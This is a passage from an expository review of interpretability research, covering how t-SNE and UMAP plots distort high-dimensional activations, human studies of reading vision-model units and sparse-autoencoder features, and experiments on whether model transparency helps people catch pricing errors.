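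A scatterplot shows one pair of dimensions, so data with five dimensions needs 10 plots, which fit on a screen, but data with 8,192 dimensions needs 33,550,336, too many to look through. Even a reader who saw every plot would miss relationships that appear only when three dimensions are considered together. Suppose x and y are each +1 or −1 at random, and z is x times y. Every scatterplot of two of these variables shows four equal piles of points at the corners of a square, as if the variables were unrelated, yet any two determine the third.

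Parallel coordinates show more dimensions in one picture. Each dimension is a vertical axis, and each data point is a line that crosses every axis at its value for that dimension. The lines between two neighbouring axes are roughly parallel if the dimensions are positively correlated, and cross in an X, which is easier to notice, if the correlation is negative. McColeman and colleagues describe an experiment in which displays that people read by angle came second to scatterplots for judging correlation. They suspect that people were using the shapes that lines form when the correlation is strongly negative.

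The reader can compare only adjacent axes, so the order of the axes matters. Showing every pair of 8,192 axes side by side at least once would take 4,096 different orders. Both displays work for a handful of dimensions that someone has already chosen, but they don't help much with choosing those dimensions.

### Why a flat picture must distort

Dimension reduction puts the points in a flat picture and is meant to keep some of the relations between them. It can't keep all the distances. At most three points on a plane can be equally far apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If A and B are 1 apart, only two places on the plane are 1 away from both, one on each side of the line AB, and they are √3 apart. A third dimension, whether on a screen or in virtual reality, raises the limit only to four points.

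In 8,192 dimensions, at most 8,193 points can all be the same distance from one another. One such set includes 8,192 points that each have a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these differ by 1 in exactly two coordinates, so they are √2 apart. The remaining point has about 0.0112 in every coordinate and is also √2 from each of the others.

Now try to draw these 8,193 points on a page with the closest two 1 centimetre apart. A disc of radius half a centimetre around each point overlaps none of the others. If the two farthest points are D centimetres apart, all the discs fit inside a circle of radius D + ½ around any one of the points. Comparing areas gives

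8,193 × ¼ ≤ (D + ½)²,

so D is at least 44 centimetres. Some pairs will look at least 44 times as far apart as others, although all the true distances are equal.

This matters for real data because random points in many dimensions tend to be almost equally far apart. A squared distance is a sum of contributions from each dimension, and when there are many independent dimensions, the variations in those contributions mostly cancel out. Squared distances typically vary by only about 1.6% with 8,192 independent, normally distributed coordinates, compared with about 32% with 20. How severe the problem is for activations therefore depends on their effective dimension, and estimates of that differ widely.

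A few extra dimensions may not be enough to avoid the distortion. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that 1,842 dimensions are always enough to keep every distance among 10,000 points accurate to within 20%. The paper presents this number as a minimum, but some datasets need far fewer dimensions.

### What the common methods keep

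Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which the points vary most and projects the points onto the plane through them. Projection can shrink the distance between two points but can't increase it. Points that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the data, but points that are close together in the plot may be close or far apart in the data. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges points so that the distances on the page match the original distances as closely as possible.

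t-SNE, introduced in 2008, concentrates on neighbours instead. It begins by converting distances into affinities, which measure how strongly each point counts others as neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the affinity of point i for point j as

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ/2σᵢ²),

where d is the original distance and the sum runs over every other point k. Affinity falls off steeply with distance, and each point's affinities add up to 1.

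The number σᵢ determines how far point i's neighbourhood reaches. The analyst chooses a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ to match it. This makes σᵢ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The adjustment discards information about density. If you made a well-separated cluster ten times as wide, its σ's would also grow about tenfold, so the affinities within it would hardly change.

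t-SNE then averages the affinities in the two directions, places the points on the page and calculates a second set of affinities, q, from their positions there. These fall off more slowly with distance, in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²). The algorithm moves the points around to reduce the mismatch

Σ p log(p/q),

summed over all pairs. Because p multiplies each term, the mismatch is large if two close neighbours end up far apart on the page. For two points that were far apart to begin with, p is close to zero, so the exact distance between them on the page hardly matters. A wide gap between two clusters in the finished plot is therefore poor evidence that they are very different.

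UMAP, introduced in 2018, starts by linking each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, with a weight on each link. It then looks for a layout on the page whose weighted links match the originals. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* says UMAP arguably keeps more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE. But UMAP still works mainly from near neighbours, and long distances and density in its pictures remain unreliable.

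### Why analysts misread the plots

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) summarises a controlled study by Jiazhi Xia and colleagues in which people identified clusters and outliers best in t-SNE and UMAP plots. They compared the density of clusters and the distances between them more accurately with methods such as PCA.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers that used dimension reduction to analyse data visually, to see whether researchers choose methods that suit their tasks. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Researchers generally used suitable methods to find neighbours, outliers and clusters. They chose much less well for tasks that depend on distance or density, often using t-SNE and UMAP even though neither suits those tasks. In 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for their choice of method.

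The review judged each paper by its method and task but not its settings, which nearly all the papers failed to report, so some of the plots it counted as misuse may have been better than average for their method. PCA and MDS also had misuse rates of around 50%, so the problem isn't specific to the two newer methods. The papers were in visualization, a field where you would expect authors and reviewers to know how to use these methods.

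To find out why this happens, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these plots. Three chose UMAP because they thought a less familiar method would invite criticism from reviewers. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and two had asked ChatGPT. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easier to interpret or looked better, with well-separated groups, and four did so without understanding what the settings did. Eight specialists in dimension reduction, interviewed separately, attributed the problem to difficult technical literature and convenient software for t-SNE and UMAP. Two of them also suspected that people naturally prefer cleanly separated clusters.

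If that preference is real, analysts who choose settings by eye risk adjusting them until the plot shows clear groups, then treating the groups as a discovery. Teaching people what the methods preserve would help only partly, because even a correctly chosen plot can look the same for very different data.

### Clusters that are absent and clusters that disappear

Bergam and colleagues proved this for t-SNE using the formula for affinity. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out. The affinities stay the same, so the plot does too.

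Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. If every point gets an extra dimension of its own, in which it has the value √500 and all the other points have 0, every squared distance grows by 1,000. The distances become √1,001 and √1,009, or about 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE produces exactly the same plots as before.

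The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For each point, it subtracts the average distance to other points in the same cluster from the average distance to points in the nearest other cluster, then divides by the larger of the two. Bergam and colleagues show that for any clustered dataset with a positive score, there is another whose score is as close to zero as you like and whose t-SNE plots are identical at every perplexity. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and the score fell from 0.67 to 0.004.

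Whether the clusters in such a dataset are "absent" is partly a matter of definition. Each point still has the same nearest neighbours in the same order, so the plot correctly shows which points are closest to each other, but it misrepresents how much closer they are. Bergam and colleagues also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes gave strikingly different plots. They designed the changes to have this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

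t-SNE can also hide clusters that are present. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. Then they added one point at the average position of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In high dimensions, the centre is closer to almost every point than the points are to each other. (If the points are all 1 apart, the centre is only about 0.71 from each.) The new point therefore becomes nearly everyone's nearest neighbour and takes affinity away from the rest. The PCA plot still showed two groups.

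The proof of this effect applies only at a perplexity of 1, where each point's affinity is entirely to its nearest neighbour. For the higher perplexities analysts use, the evidence is experimental. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could still change the shape of its clusters.

One of the experiments resembles reading a language model. RoBERTa, an older language model, had turned each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into a list of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Such points are unlikely to occur by accident in quite that form, but anyone who could influence which inputs go into a plot could use them to hide a pattern.

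t-SNE also shows outliers poorly. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing its distance from the other points by the width of those points. They proved that, with many points, this value can't be much above 3.3 in any finished t-SNE plot, even if it is a million in the original data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. When they plotted financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart.

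This seems to contradict Xia's finding that people identify outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but the two studies may be about different kinds of outlier. t-SNE's sharp boundaries help a reader decide whether a point belongs to a nearby cluster, whereas Bergam and colleagues looked at points far from everything else. Someone searching thousands of activations for a single very strange one is looking for the second kind, and would be safer having a computer measure the distances directly.

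### The argument over genomics

Biologists have argued about these plots more than anyone. In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* calls UMAP part of the field's de facto standard workflow. Chari and Pachter argue that biologists should stop relying on such plots to explore their data.

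They first tested how well the plots preserved each cell's nearest neighbours, which t-SNE and UMAP try hardest to preserve. For each cell, they compared the 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with the 30 nearest in the plot. They measured the mismatch as the share of cells in the two lists combined that appeared in only one of them, and the average was consistently above 70%. At 70%, the lists would have about 14 cells in common. The plots also distorted larger-scale relations. When they ranked how close the cell types were to each other, the rankings in the plot and the original data had a correlation of 0.4 or less.

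They also found more than 2.5 million small groups of cells in mouse embryo data in which every cell was equally far from the others. That distance was small in some groups and large in others, but both kinds looked the same in a UMAP plot. Whether a population of cells seemed to exist in one experimental condition but not another could depend on the number of neighbours chosen in the settings.

Chari and Pachter wrote a program that plots cells in any shape the user chooses, including an elephant. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as the usual t-SNE and UMAP plots. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes in those usual plots are arbitrary.

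Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same results. They reject its conclusion because both measures were based on distance, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's neighbours in the plot were the same type as the cell. The rate was above 90% on every dataset for t-SNE and UMAP, but below 62% for the elephant and PCA.

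This is compatible with Chari and Pachter's finding about neighbours. Lause and colleagues also found that the plots recovered fewer than 40% of a cell's exact nearest neighbours. If a plot replaces most of them with other cells from the same part of the data, readers can still recognise the cell's type but can't reliably find the cells most similar to it. Biologists had originally assigned the types by clustering, which might favour methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues simulated data with known types. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while the elephant and PCA did not.

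The harder disagreement is over whether plots should preserve the original distances at all. Clusters were much more distinct in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that the original distances contain a lot of noise, which it may be better to remove. Bergam and colleagues' proof partly supports this view, because independent noise in many dimensions adds a roughly constant amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores any constant added to all of them. But the same property means that t-SNE will make weak clusters look strong whether or not it removed noise, and you can't tell from the plot whether it did.

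### Forming hypotheses and testing them

Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for later calculations. They argue that the plots help people form hypotheses, such as that two groups are distinct or that a batch of measurements went wrong, which people should then check in the original data by other means. This seems right to the extent that people do this checking. In many of the misuses that Jeon and colleagues found, people drew their conclusions directly from the plot.

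With a language model, a researcher might plot the activations for thousands of sentences, notice a separate cluster, read the sentences in it and guess that they are all about legal disputes. Human vision is good at spotting such clusters. To test the guess, the researcher could train a simple classifier on the full 8,192-dimensional activations for half the sentences and check whether it identifies legal disputes in the other half. The result doesn't depend on how the plot looked. If the researcher saw no cluster, the activations could still distinguish legal disputes from other topics, since the plot could have hidden the difference.

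Software can also show where a plot is unreliable. Jeon and colleagues recommend displays that mark badly placed points, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a package for exploring distortion in t-SNE and UMAP plots. These tools could stop a researcher from pursuing a cluster that exists only in the plot. They don't replace a test on new data, because any cluster picked out by eye will differ from its surroundings in some way. Even if you cut one round cloud of points in half, the two halves will have different averages.

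## Can people tell what a single part of a network responds to?

Researchers can also test whether a person understands a single neuron or feature by showing them examples of what activates it, then asking them to predict how it will respond to new inputs. Most careful experiments of this kind use networks that process images, because people can judge a picture in seconds.

### Choosing between two images

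*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested people on units in the inner layers of the image classifier GoogLeNet, where each unit was one of the network's detectors. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

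In one version of the test, the examples were photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. In the other, they were synthetic images, made by a program that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the unit responds more strongly. Synthetic images are meant to be less ambiguous than photographs because they should contain only what the unit responds to. If a unit detects feathers, the photographs that activate it most will show whole birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the blue sky.

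People still did better with the photographs, choosing correctly 92% of the time, against 82% with synthetic images. Their correct answers also came 3.7 seconds faster on average. With no examples, they were close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result. Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs, but the comparison seems fair, since such networks usually process photographs.

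The number of examples also mattered. With a single strongly activating image, people got 73% right if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine images from each extreme of activation, people in the same experiment got 91% and 72% right. This makes sense if people work out what a unit responds to by looking for what its examples have in common.

Experts on this type of network did no better than lay people, and units that other researchers had singled out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, so they could have missed small differences.

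People can pass this test without being able to name what the unit detects. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable, and the researchers were often surprised that people had found the right image. The test therefore measures only an easy form of prediction.

Synthetic images have improved since then. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images that affect the network much as real images do, instead of just maximising one unit's response. In a study, 58 participants rated these images as clearer than older synthetic ones, and their descriptions in their own words were closer to the correct category. The study compared them only with other synthetic images, so it doesn't show whether they would work better than photographs.

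### Larger models and less extreme images

A larger network might be easier to read, because more of its features can have their own unit instead of being represented in superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) looked for this effect in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by giving the same test to more than 1,900 online workers. The study covered 767 units in nine vision models and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million, and were trained on between about 1 million and 400 million images.

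With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time on every model. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they would have known it in about 60% of trials. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and some appeared slightly harder. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to interpret. Scale didn't help among these nine models, but the largest is nearly 800 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the result doesn't show whether scale would help in much larger models.

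The 80% figure also depends on using easy test images. Zimmermann and colleagues drew both the examples and the test images from roughly the 200 most and 200 least activating photographs in a set of about 1.28 million. They then repeated the test on two models, keeping the same examples but using less extreme test images, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation.

When the examples were photographs, accuracy dropped sharply at the first step and fell further as the test images became less extreme. With synthetic examples, accuracy dropped close to chance. Units that people found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

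An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs in the set, but nearly 13,000 photographs activate it even more. People who see only the top examples evidently learn little about the rest of the range. The same worry arose with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The harder test could be unfair if strong and moderate activations have different causes, since the examples show only the strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked a sample of units and found that each one's activations formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top end. They took this to mean that the strong and moderate images reflect similar behaviour, but a neuron in superposition can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to dozens of others and still produce a smooth hump. If that happens, the top examples are a poor guide to the neuron, whether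 or not the test was fair.

### How much can people get by elimination?

Even the easy version may overstate what people understand. Suppose several of the weakly activating examples show corn, and one of the two test images does too. You can pick the other image without knowing what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored about 50% if they could succeed only by understanding it.

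Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, an older type of image network (62 people, 2,480 trials). They scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is an image network with the same basic design as a language model (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both results were significantly above chance.

The baselines differ, so raw scores can't fairly rank the two models. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues concluded that ViT-B/32 should rank higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly defines "explanation utility" as people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without one.

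But a model with a higher baseline also has less room to improve on it. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained about 26 of a possible 46, which is 57% in both cases, so the reversal depends on how you correct for the baseline. Elimination may also be more than a trick, since knowing what a unit responds to least is some knowledge of the unit. Three of Borowski's participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. Still, the control shows that a person can beat chance while knowing next to nothing about what activates a unit.

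### Where does it fire, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. In both, participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the location task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the description task, they briefly described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

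Colin and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, with a dictionary of 7,680 features for most models. They picked 559 photographs of different kinds of things and, for each, took the three features that mattered most to the model's classification, leaving out features active on more than 10% of image patches. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

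To score a click, they looked up the heatmap's value at that spot and worked out p, the fraction of the image with a lower value. If m is the same fraction for the heatmap's average value, the score is

0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m,

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

A click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5 and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. If the feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the image is cooler than average, a score of 0.86 means the person clicked on a spot hotter than about 94% of the image.

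Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but clicking at random would score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.35 in this example. Real people don't click at random and may well click on the main object in the photograph, which could earn a good score without any understanding of the feature.

The description task has two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares text with images. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and chance was 0.19. Agreement is how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

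All six models were vision transformers. The two called ViT had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. For each model, the table gives the median on the three main scores, with location out of 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
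|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images, on location, plausibility and agreement. The raw differences in plausibility were small, but SigLIP's median margin above chance was about a quarter smaller than ViT-B's.

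The location scores depend partly on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, every model's score fell by between 6 and 14 points. ViT-B still scored highest, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-B's lead is therefore convincing over DINOv2 and SigLIP, while the evidence for its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP comes more from the descriptions. Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to rate the plausibility of descriptions of CLIP's own features, although the broad pattern held when they used other models for the ratings.

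### Confidence is a poor guide

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last on location and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Their confidence correlated only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement, and some of the descriptions they were confident in were wrong.

Confidence was more useful in the earlier experiment, where Zimmermann and colleagues found that people shown photographs as examples were right more often when they said they were sure, on almost every model. With synthetic examples, this held for at most two models. Confidence may have been more useful in this experiment because the online workers chose between two answers and learned after each trial whether they were right. A researcher who names a feature after looking at its top examples is more like Colin's participants, because nothing corrects a wrong name. The researcher's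 sense of having understood the feature is therefore weak evidence, and making predictions on new inputs is worth the extra effort.

### What makes a feature readable?

The best predictor of a model's scores was locality, meaning how concentrated its features' activity is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, where a feature is equally active everywhere, to 1, where all its activity is on a single pixel. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with the location score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It is easier to tell what a feature responds to when it is active only on a dog's ear than when it is active across half the picture, including the ear, the grass and the fence.

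Locality predicted how well people described features in words as well as how well they located them, which suggests that the effect isn't simply due to the location task favouring small targets. DINOv3's training deliberately encourages local features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's.

The other predictor was whether a model groups things into the same broad categories that people do. To test this, people see three things, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, and say which two are most alike. Models whose internal representations agreed with people on these broad comparisons had higher scores, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset but weaker, non-significant correlations on a second. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, didn't predict the scores, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as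 people do.

These results come from only six models. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8, positive or negative, to be statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues tested dozens of correlations, so some could be significant by chance. The small sample also weakens their claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlation between plausibility and performance at segmentation (dividing an image into objects) was −0.77, which would be a strong trade-off if it were real, but six models are too few to tell.

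Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found, however, that units with more concentrated activity were not reliably easier for people to predict within any of the models they tested. Both results could be right, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared neurons within a model on the two-image test, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models on different tasks. But until someone shows that local features are easier to read within a single model, it is too early to conclude that training for locality would make models readable.

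### Between 20 seconds and 12 minutes per feature

Interpreting a single feature carefully takes a long time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026), 21 people interpreted two features from a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs. For each feature, participants saw five photographs divided into 16 patches, each scored from 0 to 2 for how active the feature was there. They wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted the scores for every patch of ten new photographs. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do this for both features.

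Most people in a study by Chiaburu and colleagues correctly worked out that one feature responded to tree branches and the other to water, but predicting the scores was much harder. Among the 16 people whose answers the researchers kept, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, lower than a language model achieved from written captions of the patches. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. One participant could not tell what separated a score of 1 from a score of 2. Six of the photographs did not contain the feature at all, and only 7 of the 16 people recognised this in all or nearly all cases.

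The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers picked two strongly active features, each with an obvious subject, and excluded participants whose explanations for both were missing or very vague. Even so, people who knew the right word for a feature had at best a rough idea of when it would be active.

At 12.5 minutes per feature, one of Colin's dictionaries would take

7,680 × 12.5 minutes = 96,000 minutes = 1,600 hours,

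or 40 working weeks for one person to cover one layer of one fairly small model. Having a second person check each feature would double that.

This is a high estimate, because most of the 25 minutes probably went to the 320 patch scores, which people need for a test but not for choosing a name. Colin's participants were far quicker, each giving about 36 answers in 10 to 13 minutes, or roughly one every 20 seconds. At that speed, a person could get through 7,680 features in about 43 hours, but each feature would get only one click or one short description, with no check on whether it was right.

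Language models often have larger dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses one with 131,000 features, which would take 18 weeks at the fast rate and nearly 14 years at the slow one. The dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet would take 94 years at the fast rate and about 3,500 years at the slow one. Money is less of an obstacle for small networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Using machines is much cheaper. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that automatically labelling and scoring 540 language-model features cost about $50.

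### Do the results carry over to language models?

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), people wrote descriptions of language-model features and rated how interpretable each one was from 0 to 100. Features chosen at random from sparse autoencoders averaged 52.8, significantly higher than neurons. Features that took part in a particular computation scored higher, averaging 62.3 for the task of making verbs agree with their subjects and 81.5 for classifying biographies.

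This is a reason to be careful with Colin's scores too, because those features were also chosen for their importance to the model's answer. A feature picked at random from the same dictionary might well be harder to interpret.

The raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and the paper acknowledges that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. A larger problem is that ratings record how interpretable a feature seems, which can be misleading, as people's impressions of DINOv2 show. It is also hard to fill this gap by combining studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of these tools in language processing and found that differences in aims and settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well the tools work.

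It isn't clear whether text should be easier or harder to interpret than images. Words already have meanings, so a feature that responds to one word or topic may be easy to name. But a person can take in nine photographs almost at a glance, while nine passages of 100 words take three or four minutes to read at a normal speed. A feature's activity on one word can also depend on something several paragraphs earlier, which a short extract may leave out. The photographs in these experiments mostly showed familiar objects and animals. Language models also have to track grammar and the direction of an argument, which a person can't point to as they could an object in a photograph.

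All these image experiments also covered only what activates a unit or feature, not what it does to the rest of the network. For language models, researchers often list the tokens that a feature makes more or less likely, alongside the text that activates it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) works through an example with the word "growing". For one feature active on that word, the short label written by a person missed some of what the machine-written label described, and the machine-written label seemed partly wrong when compared with the text that activated the feature most. Even if both labels were corrected, finding out how the feature changes the model's answer would take an experiment on the model.

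## Does looking at internals help people find faults in a model?

A person can name a feature correctly, or even predict when it will be active, and still be no better at noticing that a model is wrong or works in a way nobody intended. To test whether seeing the internals helps people notice such faults, researchers need a model with a fault they already know about. They show its workings to some people but not to others, then compare how well each group spots the fault. Asking people whether they liked a display or trusted the model is much easier, but neither answer shows whether they could find the model's faults.

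### A model with nothing hidden

The largest experiments of this kind used a model so simple that people could see all of it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online workers across four experiments to estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The workers did this with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

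Some participants saw a "clear" model, which showed the numbers it used, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw a "black box", which showed only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the versions of the model gave the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in people's behaviour should have come from how the researchers presented the model.

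In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. The last two apartments had odd layouts, with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced both because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the three-bathroom apartment, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

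Seeing the numbers helped people predict the model, and those with the clear two-fact version guessed its predictions most accurately. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, although on average they would have done better to copy the model. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

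Seeing the numbers did harm on the three-bathroom apartment, where people with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than people with a black box. The two-bathroom apartment had actually been sold, so the researchers could compare estimates with the sale price. People with no model were the most accurate, followed by people with a black box and then people with a clear model. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to match typical American ones, gave much the same results.

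### Was it too much information?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layouts because the numbers overloaded them. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, because participants' guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People with a clear model guessed its prediction accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a black box guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

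In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This time, people with a clear model corrected its mistakes as well as the others did. Both explanations fit this result, because participants had already studied each apartment and were now anchored to their own estimates.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the first anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. Transparency again did harm, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly.

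Transparency had a modest effect. The test statistics from the three experiments that found it imply that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the clear model would give a price closer to the inflated one roughly 55 to 60% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Overload is also probably the wrong name for this effect. The clear model in the fourth experiment used only two facts, well within the four variables that adults can relate at once. If the amount of information were the problem, eight facts should have done more harm than two, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of facts on how well people caught mistakes. The clear eight-fact model did give the worst results on other measures, including how well people predicted its output. The numbers may have drawn attention away from the apartment, or they may have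 seemed to justify the price, since a high price seems reasonable once you know that each bathroom adds $350,000. The red message would counteract overload or either of these effects.

The researchers did use the internals to find the fault. They designed the odd apartments after noticing that the model put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for weaknesses in the model, while the participants were trying to price apartments. The experiments therefore show that transparency can hinder someone who uses a model case by case, but not that it hinders someone who audits one.

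### Which details cost the most time

An auditor still has to read whatever the display contains. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how different kinds of detail slow people down. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take implausibly long.

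People needed about one more second for each extra line of rules, two more for each extra item in a line's conclusion, and six more for each new concept. A concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once, such as a particular kind of weather together with a particular mood. Repeating the individual conditions in more lines had no reliable effect.

Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster if each concept had a name that later lines could refer to. Instead, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the rules spelled the concept out each time. The names may have made the rules harder to scan. The result is compatible with the idea that chunks save space in working memory, because a chunk helps only after a person has learned it, and these participants were seeing every concept for the first time. Similarly, researchers who build an attribution graph know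 what went into each labelled group of features, but a colleague who sees only the finished diagram has to learn the groups first.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The kind of question mattered more. "What if" questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong. Tracing a model's computation largely means answering such questions. But the study used rules that were complete and correct by design, so it measured how hard it is to read an explanation, not whether reading one reveals a fault.

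### Cues that nobody has pointed out

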